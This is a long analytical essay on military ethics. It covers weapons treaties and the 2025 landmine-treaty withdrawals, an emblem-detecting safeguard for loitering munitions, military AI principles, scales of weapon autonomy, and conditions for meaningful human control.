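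Whether the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans a laser depends on what its designer intended. The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but not of range-finders and other lasers that may blind someone by accident. This is close to Forge's distinction between a weapon's primary purpose and its accidental uses.

The 1997 Ottawa Treaty applies directly to weapons designers. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The ban covers mines that the victim sets off, but a soldier may still lie in wait with a similar charge and fire it by wire. An objection to killing whoever happens to walk past therefore became a question about how the charge is set off.

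The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area, because the bombs kill civilians both during the attack and for years afterwards, when people step on those that failed to explode. But it exempts a munition if it carries fewer than ten small bombs, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Governments with humanitarian motives thus made a bomb's ability to find its own target one of the conditions for exemption from the ban.

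Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, provides a more general check. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty therefore begins before the weapon is built. It also covers modifications, so adding a safeguard to an old missile would require a new review.

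Galliott and Scholz point out that reviewers have usually assumed that humans decide when to use a weapon, and have assessed only how well it performs. If the weapon makes part of that decision, reviewers have to assess the decision too. An obvious weakness of the process is that states review their own weapons and need not publish the results. Reviews also determine only whether a weapon is lawful.

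Even if one calls all of this compliance, the rule against explosive bullets exists because people cared about wounded soldiers. A soldier hit by a bullet without the explosive is better off, even if the engineer who left it out did not share that concern.

### When a limit becomes expensive

The mine ban is also good evidence for the more cynical view that institutions drop ethical limits under pressure. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that on 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty, citing the threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus. Finland's prime minister said much the same in April. By 20 August all five countries had formally given six months' notice of withdrawal.

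The three Baltic states left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, according to MAG, a mine-clearance charity, which expected Finland to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Global Rift confirms that all five have now left. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that this is the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, according to ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service.

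Other governments have loosened their limits without leaving the mine ban treaty. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. It also does not let a country withdraw during an armed conflict. The United States never joined, but it had its own restrictive policy until the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded it on 2 December 2025. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again, and Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*, warns that the Finnish plan could harm civilians.

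Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The five withdrawals cannot explain that figure, because none took effect until the last days of the year. They do show that a government can abandon a moral limit when it decides that it needs the weapon. Limits on how states fight are meant for states that might have to fight, and these five left when war began to look likely. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, called the withdrawals "remarkably bad faith" in a statement quoted by Mines Action Canada (2025).

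The treaty still has 162 members, however, and 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines. It also seems to have influenced the United States, which refused to sign. Abramson reports that the country made no new anti-personnel mines for decades, used them only in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine. Some of that restraint probably had other causes, such as the kinds of war the United States was fighting. But the treaty's limit held for a quarter of a century before it failed in five countries, and it has prevented a lot of harm.

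The ban on blinding lasers has held up better, but it is hard to know how much credit the ban deserves, because armies may not have wanted these weapons very much. Governments can easily keep a ban on a weapon they don't much want, and doing so is little evidence of whether they would keep a ban on one they value.

The American mine policy also shows that a designer can respond to the same moral worry in more than one way. Hegseth's memo lets commanders decide where to lay "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. This addresses the risk that a mine will kill a farmer's child twenty years after the war, but it does not protect a child who steps on one in the first week. The treaty bans both kinds of mine.

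### From a value to a test

A ban requires an army to give up a weapon. A safeguard asks for much less, so armies might be more willing to keep it. Value-sensitive design is a method for producing safeguards deliberately, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman began to develop in the 1990s. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, in *Taming the Killer Robot*, recommend it for military AI. Applied to the loitering munition, it might go like this:

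1. The engineers list everyone the munition could affect, including people who will never operate it. Besides the launch crew and the tank crews, there may be medics, patients and farmers in the search area.
2. They identify the values at stake, such as care for the wounded, and find out what those values involve in practice. Medics might tell them that ambulances drive at night without lights, or that crews cover their emblems because the enemy shoots at them.
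3. They turn the value into a norm: the munition must not attack a medical vehicle or building that displays a red cross or red crescent.
4. They turn the norm into a requirement that somebody can test. For instance, when an emblem at least a metre wide is in the camera's view for two seconds in daylight, the munition must break off in at least 99 of 100 approaches.
5. They test it, and go back to an earlier step if the results or the medics show that they have missed something.

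Each translation loses something. Care for the wounded includes patients in an unmarked barn, but the norm covers only marked places, and the requirement covers only large emblems in daylight. Schwarz objects to roughly this kind of loss. But going step by step lets the engineers see what they have left out and tell the people who will use the weapon.

The emblem is the safeguard that Galliott raised in his exchange with Forge. He and Jason Scholz call the general idea "minimally-just" AI. The ordinary military targeting process still chooses the target. As the weapon approaches, it looks for things it must not hit, including protected emblems, signs of surrender and sites on a stored list. If it finds one that the planners did not expect, it aborts the strike and logs the event. This is much less ambitious than software that would judge whether each attack is lawful.

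#### Testing it

The requirement in the fourth step is hard to test. If the munition really missed one emblem in 100, its chance of recognising the emblem in 299 approaches in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. So the engineers need 299 successes in a row before they can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 100. The test approaches must also resemble those in the war. If the munition recognises 99 per cent of emblems in clear air but only 70 per cent through smoke, and a fifth of real approaches are through smoke, it will recognise 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 70 = 93.2 per cent and miss about one in 15. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* faults critics of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure, but anyone who advertises a single success rate makes the same mistake.

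Galliott and Scholz rely on two experiments with stop signs and report no tests with emblems. In one, researchers put marks that looked like wear and tear on stop signs, and an image classifier identified every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. In the other, a detector, which first has to find the sign in the scene, recognised the altered signs every time. Galliott and Scholz think the first team made the classifier too easy to fool by cropping the pictures by hand. But other researchers have since fooled detectors as well, and results for stop signs may not hold for a red cross on a muddy ambulance.

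#### Missed and faked emblems

*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* is more optimistic, at least about emblems on roofs and vehicles, which are usually large and high in contrast. It mentions the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that an American aircraft attacked in October 2015. The charity marks its buildings with its own flags rather than a red cross, so an emblem detector might well have found nothing there. A list of coordinates would have been more useful, since the charity had given American forces the hospital's location beforehand, but only if someone had loaded the list into the weapon.

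A munition may also fail to detect an emblem if snow covers it or if the munition approaches from the wrong side, and a heat-sensing camera may not pick up paint at all. The law also protects hospitals that display no emblem, so even a perfect emblem detector would identify only some of the places an attacker must spare.

An enemy could also paint a red cross on a tank. This is perfidy, the war crime of abusing legal protection to deceive an opponent. Galliott and Scholz answer that armies could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that a conspicuous symbol is easy to monitor from the air. They also mention a possible emblem visible to a weapon's sensor but not to people, which would be harder to monitor.

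False alarms may be a bigger reason for armies to abandon the safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army launches 1,000 strikes, ten of them mistakenly aimed at marked medical sites. The detector catches nine. It also wrongly detects an emblem in 2 per cent of the other 990 strikes, aborting about 20 more. Commanders will see about 29 aborted strikes, of which about 20 were mistakes, and some of those mistakes will have let a real tank escape. Preventing nine attacks on medical sites surely justifies wasting 20 munitions. But an army that is losing may disagree and switch off the detector, which is much easier than leaving a treaty.

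#### What the emblem does not settle

The safeguard prevents some accidents but not deliberate attacks, because the weapon aborts only when the emblem is unexpected. Galliott and Scholz chose this rule so that an army that knows an emblem is fake can still attack. But planners who want to destroy a known hospital can also enter its emblem as expected.

More importantly, the emblem does not settle how to treat people who do not display it. A frightened conscript asleep in his barracks has no red cross on the roof. People have to decide whether to kill him, and whether to fight the war at all.

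### Principles, and what they are used for

Armed forces have also adopted general principles for military AI. According to Galliott and colleagues' summary of the Pentagon's 2020 list, military AI should be *responsible*, meaning that people use appropriate judgement and care. It should be *equitable*, with as little unintended bias as possible, and *traceable*, with methods and data that others can audit. It should also be *reliable*, which requires rigorous standards of safety and effectiveness, and *governable*, so that people can disable a system that does something unintended.

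For the team building the munition, this would mean keeping records of the training data, checking that the data includes tractors as well as tanks, testing under realistic conditions and providing a way to shut the munition down. These steps are worthwhile, but none of the five principles covers what the munition may be used for.

Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt propose 11 principles of their own.

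| Principle | What it asks of designers |
|---|---|
| Socially accepted and politically legitimate | Fit the weapon's rules to its society's values, with regular review by independent experts |
| Nationally compliant | Follow national law, such as rules on air safety and privacy |
| Interoperable | Make the system work with those of allies |
| Justified and explainable | Let people scrutinise past decisions and predict future ones |
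| Under human control and accountability | Make it possible to trace who is responsible, though not necessarily with a person in or on the loop |
| Safe and secure | Obtain certification, preferably to an international standard |
| Ethical by design | Look for moral problems early, for instance with value-sensitive design |
| Free of unjust bias | Check training data, such as face databases that contain mostly light-skinned people |
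| Good for military personnel | Avoid eroding soldiers' skills or causing them psychological harm |
| Sensitive to the environment | Limit damage to nature, and recognise the symbol that protects cultural sites |
| Ready for malfunction | Make the system fail safely, for instance by cutting off its fire control |

The last principle is the easiest to apply in engineering. The article cites a 2007 accident in which a malfunctioning Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed South African soldiers during an exercise. Making a system compatible with allies' systems, on the other hand, is useful to any alliance, including one fighting an unjust war.

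The article acknowledges that the principles in such lists can be vague, can conflict with one another, and may go unenforced, which invites the charge of "ethics washing", or using ethical language to look responsible without changing anything. It proposes oversight by independent experts as the remedy. As evidence that experts can influence large organisations, it cites Google's AI ethics board, which lasted little more than a week before a public row over its members ended it. That shows that a board can embarrass a company, but the row was not about stopping a weapon.

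Galliott and colleagues give no example of a list of principles that changed or stopped a weapon. The closest is Singapore's reluctance to buy arms that its neighbours would find too aggressive, which they attribute to the government's defensive foreign policy. The lack of examples is weak evidence that principles never work, because a weapon changed or cancelled inside a classified programme would leave little public trace.

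Google's experience with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, is better documented. Google gave up its contract in 2018 because of protests by its staff and the public, and it published its AI principles, which included a pledge not to build weapons, in response to the same dispute. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and its Maven Smart System is now in service. In February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google dropped it, and its executives cited global competition over AI as part of the reason.

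Schwarz thinks that ethical language can do harm even while the limits hold. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, she traces the idea of ethical weapons to the drone strikes of the Obama years, whose defenders said that precision would spare civilians. She replies that a convenient weapon makes people more willing to use force. As a hypothetical example, if a more precise weapon halves the civilian deaths per strike from two to one, but commanders order three times as many strikes, then 100 strikes that kill 200 civilians become 300 strikes that kill 300. Schwarz gives no figures, and it is hard to say how many strikes commanders would have ordered with older weapons. But anyone who calls a weapon ethical because it is accurate needs to know whether people will use it more often.

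Safeguards and paperwork can also weaken people's sense of responsibility. Schwarz borrows the term "agency laundering" for inserting a technical system into a decision in a way that obscures who is morally responsible. Filler calls AI a potential "moral car wash", because layers of computation and procedure can let leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act. A commander might well find it easier to launch a munition that has passed every test on the Pentagon's list.

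### Whether the phrase contradicts itself

These are serious reasons to distrust people who advertise ethical weapons, but they do not show that the idea is incoherent. A safeguard that makes commanders too ready to attack may do more harm than good, but one can only make that comparison if the safeguard does some good. Likewise, anyone who complains that governments abandon moral limits under pressure assumes that there were limits to abandon.

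The phrase "ethical weapons" is ambiguous because "ethical" can describe a feature, a weapon or an attack. Galliott and colleagues mix these meanings when they call a weapon with minimally-just AI "inherently ethical by design". One of their reasons is that it would have better effects than the same weapon without the AI. That is a good reason to add the AI, but it does not show that the weapon should exist, and they also say that not every use of it would be ethical. *Is there a right to use military force below the threshold* makes the related argument that nobody can justify using drones or autonomous weapons without first justifying the military force itself.

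An engineer can therefore consistently believe that the emblem detector was included for moral reasons, that it works, and that her country should never have built the munition. An invading army that fits the detector to its munitions will probably kill fewer patients, but it will still have no right to invade.

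## Whether weapon autonomy comes in degrees

Philosophers who call a person autonomous usually mean that she can reflect on her reasons for acting and reject them. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it performs some task without a person's help, which even a thermostat does. This second kind of autonomy plainly comes in degrees, but several arguments about weapons confuse it with the first.

### Acting alone and thinking for oneself

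In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) distinguishes acting autonomously from possessing autonomy. A machine acts autonomously if nobody oversees its decisions while it runs, even though people gave it the framework that produces them. To possess autonomy, it would have to judge that framework for itself, and might reject it. A loitering munition that passes over a tractor and dives on a tank is acting autonomously, but it would possess autonomy only if it could conclude that the war was unjust and abandon the attack.

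Bellaby thinks armies should use neither weapons that merely act autonomously nor weapons that possess autonomy. People remain responsible for the first kind, but if such a weapon learned its behaviour from data, they may be unable to predict or stop what it does. The second kind could disobey, which Bellaby thinks would make it too unpredictable to be useful. This second argument seems hasty, because soldiers also possess autonomy and sometimes disobey, and armies still find them useful.

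The distinction between independence from a user and the philosophers' kind of autonomy is a good one. Removing a munition's radio link makes it more independent of its user but no closer to reflecting on the war. Some AI models now refuse requests and give reasons, which looks a little more like the philosophers' kind of autonomy, although people trained them to do that as well.

These weapons are autonomous only in the sense that they act without human intervention. Responsibility could shift to a weapon only if it had the kind of autonomy a person has. People who confuse the two kinds may conclude, for example, that the officer who launched an autonomous weapon is not responsible for what it hit, because the weapon made the decision. A better argument for a responsibility gap is that the officer could not have foreseen what the weapon would do. This argument depends on what she knew, so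 it applies equally to a very simple machine.

An autonomous weapon can attack without further intervention, but people may still be able to limit or stop it. The conclusion that nobody can control such a weapon relies on a different sense of "autonomous", in which a thing governs itself and so is by definition not under anyone else's control.

The confusion can also make autonomous weapons seem further away than they are. For years the British Ministry of Defence used the word "autonomous" only for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". By that standard no existing weapon was autonomous, and a government could promise never to build one while buying weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous. A House of Lords committee complained that the definition differed from those used elsewhere.

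### Three scales

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Many people at the time assumed that a system either was automated or was not, and according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the two engineers proposed their levels to counter that idea. The original table ran to three pages, so most writers use a shortened version:

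1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if the person asks.
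9. It acts, and tells the person only if its program determines that it should.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The top levels differ mostly in what the computer reports after it has acted. This matters to someone steering a robot arm on the seabed, who can correct a mistake on the next attempt, but much less to someone whose munition has already exploded. A landmine belongs near the top of this scale, even though it may contain no computer, because it explodes without input from an operator and sends no report.

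The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted this kind of scale to weapons. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he describes five levels and gives a verdict on each.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
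| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 even though nothing happens at that level until a person agrees. His reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. He also worries about it at level 2 if the program ranks its list, because people may simply take the target at the top.

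The Pentagon's three categories are coarser. Semi-autonomous weapons correspond to roughly levels 1 to 3, operator-supervised autonomous weapons to about level 4, and unsupervised autonomous weapons to level 5.

People can agree about a weapon's level and still disagree about whether to allow it. Sharkey draws the line between levels 2 and 3, while Miller, who would accept some weapons with a human on the loop, draws it between 4 and 5. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon starts at level 4. By Sharkey's standard, a warship's close-in gun in automatic mode is unacceptable, even though it shoots at missiles and hardly anyone in the debate wants to ban it. Either nearly everyone is wrong about the gun, or a weapon's level does not determine whether it is acceptable.

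### More than one dimension

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science, wanted to drop levels of autonomy altogether. A mission involves many functions, and people and computers can divide each of them differently from one moment to the next. The Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) describes how the armed services had spent time and money turning Sheridan's levels into development plans, as if a vehicle operated at one level throughout its mission and engineers should aim for the next one up.

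Sheridan himself was surprised by how seriously people took the levels. In 2000, he and two colleagues divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and assigned each stage its own level of automation. Software that recommends targets, for example, automates most of the gathering and analysis but leaves the choice of action to a person.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, argues in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015) that people use "autonomy" for three different things: the relationship between the machine and the person in command, the complexity of the machine, and the type of function it performs. A toaster and a landmine both work by simple mechanical switches, and neither needs a person once someone has set it going. The most important difference between them is what they do. Scharre concludes that calling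 a machine "fully autonomous" is meaningless without saying what it does by itself.

He calls the three dimensions independent, and they are in the sense that knowing one does not tell you the others. In practice, though, a change in one can lead to changes in the others. An army that gets a better recognition program, for example, may stop supervising a munition or let it search for more kinds of target.

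Other dimensions concern the limits people place on a weapon's use. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, groups these limits into controls on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack, controls on its operating environment, and controls on how people interact with it. A commander can use them to set how long and over what area the weapon operates, and how much time a supervisor has to intervene.

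The table shows how the three recurring examples rate on Sharkey's scale and on six dimensions, assuming that the munition has no radio link and that the software recommends one target at a time.

| | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Loitering munition | Software that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey's level | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Functions the machine performs | Finding, selecting and attacking | Finding, selecting and attacking | Finding and proposing |
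| Complexity | Fairly low: it works from speed and heading | Medium: it compares sensor readings with a profile | High: it combines many kinds of data |
| Running time | Minutes or hours | Twenty minutes | Months |
| Area | The air around the ship | One search area | Possibly a whole war zone |
| Targets | Incoming missiles | One model of tank, with its crew | Many kinds, possibly including people |
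| Time for a person to intervene | Seconds | None after launch | As long as commanders allow |

On Sharkey's scale, the munition is the most autonomous, followed by the gun and then the software. The software ranks first in complexity, area and range of targets, with the munition second and the gun last. Ranking by duration could give yet another order, since the gun may run for longer than the munition.

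Anyone assessing how dangerous a weapon is has to consider the size of its search area, whether or not that counts as part of its autonomy. One could object that the size of the area has nothing to do with autonomy, since a dog on a long lead has more room to roam than a dog on a short one but is no better at looking after itself. This disagreement is partly about terminology.

In a hypothetical case, an army launches one munition without a radio link, at level 5, to search a square kilometre of desert for two minutes. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a civilian truck is in the area, and a 5 per cent chance that the munition would mistake the truck for a tank, the risk of a mistaken attack is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent.

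The army sends another munition over a town for several hours. It has a radio link and a supervisor who can veto its attacks, so it is at level 4. Its software is also better and mistakes only 1 per cent of trucks for tanks. But it passes 200 trucks. If the supervisor stops half of the mistaken attacks, the chance that it attacks at least one truck is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Even a supervisor who stopped nine out of ten would leave the risk at about 18 per cent. The munition at the lower level is far more dangerous to civilians because of where the army uses it and for how long.

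### From degrees to rules

Many people who think that autonomy comes in degrees also think that the law should treat weapons accordingly. The simplest form of the argument is:

1. Weapons can be more or less autonomous.
2. The risks of a weapon vary with how autonomous it is.
3. Rules should be stricter where the risks are greater.
4. So rules should vary with how autonomous a weapon is.

If "how autonomous" means a level on Sharkey's scale, the two munitions are a counterexample to the second premise. The premise is more plausible if the phrase covers all the dimensions, but then the conclusion no longer supports writing one rule for each level. Lawmakers' rules would also need to account for targets, places and times.

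Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, suggest writing "if-then" rules (2019). The "if" part describes the risk by stating what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part states which of five levels of human control the law requires for that use. They take the levels from Sharkey with small changes. At level 4, for instance, a supervisor can override the weapon's choices and abort an attack, with no mention of a fixed time to veto.

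By default, a person would have to choose the target, either unaided (level 1) or from a program's suggestions (level 2). States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Level 4 might be enough for a system that only defends against objects, such as shells and missiles, in a sufficiently predictable setting. Level 3 might be enough if people had already chosen the target while planning the attack and the operator only had to confirm that nothing relevant had changed. It might also be enough against people or crewed vehicles in a place with no civilians, such as a desert or the high seas, because the operator could still check whether someone was surrendering.

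A weapon that can loiter, learn or coordinate its attacks in a swarm is harder to predict, which counts in favour of levels 1 and 2. Level 5 would not be acceptable unless the time and area were so narrow that the user had in effect chosen the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini assign level 1 to a case in which an officer fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because the officer chose that line.

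The warship's gun would pass on the open sea, but the same gun in the same mode might not pass in a busy strait with airliners overhead. The loitering munition would fail because it waits over an area and looks for crewed tanks that nobody has chosen. To use it, the army would have to add a radio link and have a person pick each tank.

The recommending software is a harder case. It operates at level 3, so it would fail the default rule when it finds new targets in places where civilians live. Amoroso and Tamburrini are thus stricter about this software than the Pentagon, which classes it as semi-autonomous. But an army could comply by having the software show two targets instead of one and asking the operator to choose, which would move it to level 2. If the second target were obviously worse, the operator would have no more control than before. A rule of this kind needs a test of whether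 the operator is really making a choice, which the levels do not provide.

The history of the British Brimstone missile gives the proposal some support. In one mode, the missile searches for targets within a "kill box" that a person has drawn. An early version had only this autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let aircrew select the target with a laser. This shows that a military user may reject autonomous attacks in a place full of civilians, though the same user might still accept them against a column of tanks in open country.

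### Whether the law needs a single line

A critic can accept that weapon autonomy comes in degrees and still want a simple ban. Drunkenness is a matter of degree, but the law sets a fixed limit on drivers' blood alcohol. The 400-gram limit on exploding projectiles worked in the same way. The governments needed a number, although nobody thought that a projectile's cruelty changed suddenly at that weight. States could likewise ban every weapon above some level of autonomy.

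This is correct, and it defeats the argument that states cannot ban autonomous weapons because there is no natural boundary around them. But the case for varied rules need not depend on that argument. Each of Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules is a sharp line, so they disagree with the critic about how many lines to draw.

A single line is easier to understand and harder to argue around. Every extra condition gives lawyers another word to dispute. One such word is "defensive", since, as Forge pointed out, a ship's gun can protect a fleet on its way to invade another country. But a single line would have to either ban the gun or permit much else.

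*Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) examines how states might prohibit some of these weapons and set limits and requirements for the others. In this mixed approach, the prohibition would draw a sharp line, and the requirements could vary.

Whichever approach states choose, a limit based on autonomy is harder to check than one based on weight. An inspector can weigh a shell, but two munitions can look identical even if only one requires a person's approval, because the difference is in their software.

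### The choice to kill

Some critics think the step from level 3 to level 4 matters far more than the others, although numbering the levels from 1 to 5 makes the steps look equal. A person decides on each attack up to level 3, but from level 4 upwards an attack can go ahead without anyone having decided on it. A human target may then die although nobody chose to kill that person in particular. On this view, the change is one of kind, and it is misleading to treat it as one more step along a scale.

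The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives a reason to think this step is special. He argues that even in war we must acknowledge the people we attack as persons, and that we can't do this when nobody decides whether they should live or die. Another philosopher, Susanne Burri, disagrees and compares such a weapon to a lion, which does not disrespect the animals it hunts. Her comparison shows that the machine is not disrespectful, but Sparrow's complaint is better understood as being about the people who sent it.

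A more serious reply is that soldiers often kill people whom nobody chose individually. An officer who orders artillery to shell a wood full of enemy troops does not know who is behind which tree. Orders can be arranged in a series: shoot that man, attack that platoon, shell that wood for ten minutes, destroy any tank of this model in that valley before noon. With each order, the officer knows less about who will die, and it is not obvious at which point the officer stops choosing who is killed.

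The last two orders still differ. The officer who shells the wood knows when and where the shells will land, but the user of an autonomous weapon, as the ICRC (2021) points out, does not know when or where it will strike. The difference seems to matter morally, but it shrinks as the area and period of the search get smaller, so a munition that searches one field for thirty seconds is not very different from a shell.

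The threshold also depends on the target. At level 4, the ship's gun destroys missiles that nobody chose individually, but missiles cannot be wronged. So anyone who believes in the threshold should place it at attacks on *people* that no human decided to make, rather than at a particular level. The ICRC draws one of its proposed lines this way, recommending a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

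States could add such a ban to a set of if-then rules, but they could not relax it for more accurate weapons. If the only reason to require human control is to reduce mistakes, a weapon that makes few enough mistakes should eventually need less of it. But if it is wrong to kill someone without anyone deciding to, even a perfectly accurate weapon would need just as much human control. Supporters of graduated rules have to say which of these they believe, because otherwise they may agree on today's rules and disagree completely once the weapons improve.

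### Weapons that change level

A weapon's level of autonomy can change. A warship's crew can turn a gun's automatic mode on or off. With other weapons, something the enemy does can change the level.

In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia in an operation called Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, while the drones could adjust their paths, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact even after losing the radio signal. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could also keep pursuing a target after losing contact, but only if a person had already selected it. Losing the connection in such cases prevents the operator from calling off the attack but does not change who chose the target.

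The Turkish Kargu-2 is more controversial. Its manufacturer, STM, says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between the operator and the munition. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which STM disputes. If the analysts are right, the drone operated at a higher level of autonomy in Libya than the one STM advertises.

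A software update may be enough to let a drone with a camera and a guidance system choose targets, so a law that applied only to what a weapon *can* do would cover a great many drones. If the law instead applied only to how people use the weapon, it would be of little use until after an attack, and the explosion might have destroyed the evidence.

One partial answer is to regulate what the weapon does when it loses contact, which engineers have to decide anyway. They could program the munition to fly to a safe place and shut down, to continue only against a target that a person has already selected, or to start searching by itself. If they choose the last option, an enemy can move the munition to level 5 by jamming its radio. It would then make sense to judge the munition by the standards for level 5 from the beginning, even if its users expect to keep contact. An army could still change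 the program later, but it could not describe a predictable loss of human control as an accident.

### Updating the Pentagon's categories

The Pentagon's categories came under review in 2026. In June, President Trump directed the American military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. In July, Just Security argued for keeping the three categories and clarifying them.

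One request is for a clearer account of how narrow a "specific target group" has to be, since the directive doesn't limit a group's size or how far apart its members can be. An army that defined its groups loosely enough could call almost any weapon semi-autonomous.

The other request concerns what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out a series of steps and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear where such a system would fit in the Pentagon's categories, which describe individual weapons. A planning system might find the targets, match each one with a weapon and draft the orders, while every weapon remained semi-autonomous. Adding another level to the scale would not help much, because the planning happens before any weapon is involved. The advice to specify who performs each function seems more useful.

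Even then, an officer who reads a plan with 40 targets and approves them all at once would be at Sharkey's level 3, because she has approved every attack. She would be at the same level if she had examined the targets one by one. To tell the two cases apart, the Pentagon would also have to ask how many targets a single approval may cover.

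## What makes human control meaningful

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) show that a person in the loop may have little control over a weapon. They imagine someone sitting in a room. Whenever a light bulb comes on, she presses a button that fires a weapon. She knows nothing about the target and would have pressed the button whatever it was.

Giving her a veto would not help. If the weapon fired unless she pressed the button within ten seconds, she would still have no grounds for deciding whether to press it.

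### Two early lists of conditions

In 2013, Article 36 listed three requirements for meaningful control. First, the operator and the planners need adequate *information* about the target area, why a particular target was suggested, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. The person in the light-bulb room fails this requirement because she acts without any information. Second, a person must take a positive *action* to start the attack. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be *accountable* for the outcome.

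Article 36 (2016) added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people need to judge and act in time. It also argued that, of two weapons in equally complex environments, the one that searches a larger area for longer is under less control, because people may wander into the area or the commander's aims may change after launch.

Article 36, the group, also worries that "attack" could be defined too broadly. If a brigade counted a week of strikes across a province as a single attack, one legal judgement at the start could cover hundreds of explosions. The group therefore wants a person to make a new legal judgement about each attack at the lowest tactical level.

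Horowitz, a political scientist, and Scharre start instead from how people already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows about the target only from sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems, like the warship's gun, whose crews do not approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre think people control all these weapons, and they look for what the cases have in common.

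| | Article 36 | Horowitz and Scharre |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Adequate information on the target, the context, the technology and the likely effects | Enough to judge whether the action is lawful |
| Decision | A positive action to start each attack | An informed, conscious decision to use the weapon |
| Time | Timely judgement, and possibly a way to intervene if the weapon runs for long | No separate condition |
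| Technology | Predictable, reliable and transparent | Designed and tested for effective control |
| Training | Not listed separately | Required |
| Accountability | For commanders and for those who make and maintain the technology | Follows if people decide consciously with enough information |

They reject a stricter standard that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed in 2014. It required a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly calling off the attack. They point out that catapult crews lacked both.

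This is a fair objection to demanding perfect knowledge. But Horowitz and Scharre also say a practical definition can't rule out weapons that people use today without controversy, which seems a weaker argument. A lack of controversy may only show that people are used to a weapon. If armies used the loitering munition for twenty years and people stopped objecting, the same reasoning would require a definition that allowed it.

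The two lists largely overlap, and by either one, the person in the light-bulb room does not have meaningful control. But neither list is based on a general theory of what it means to be in control.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look for a theory of meaningful human control in the philosophy of free will. Philosophers in that field have long asked how people can control their actions if their genes, upbringing and brain chemistry cause them. *Incompatibilists* think such causes rule out moral responsibility, while *compatibilists* think people can still be responsible, provided their actions come about in the right way.

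Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a compatibilist theory of responsibility, which allows them to ask which kinds of delegation to machines preserve control. If responsibility instead depended on a special power that only humans have, handing any decision to a machine might seem to destroy it.

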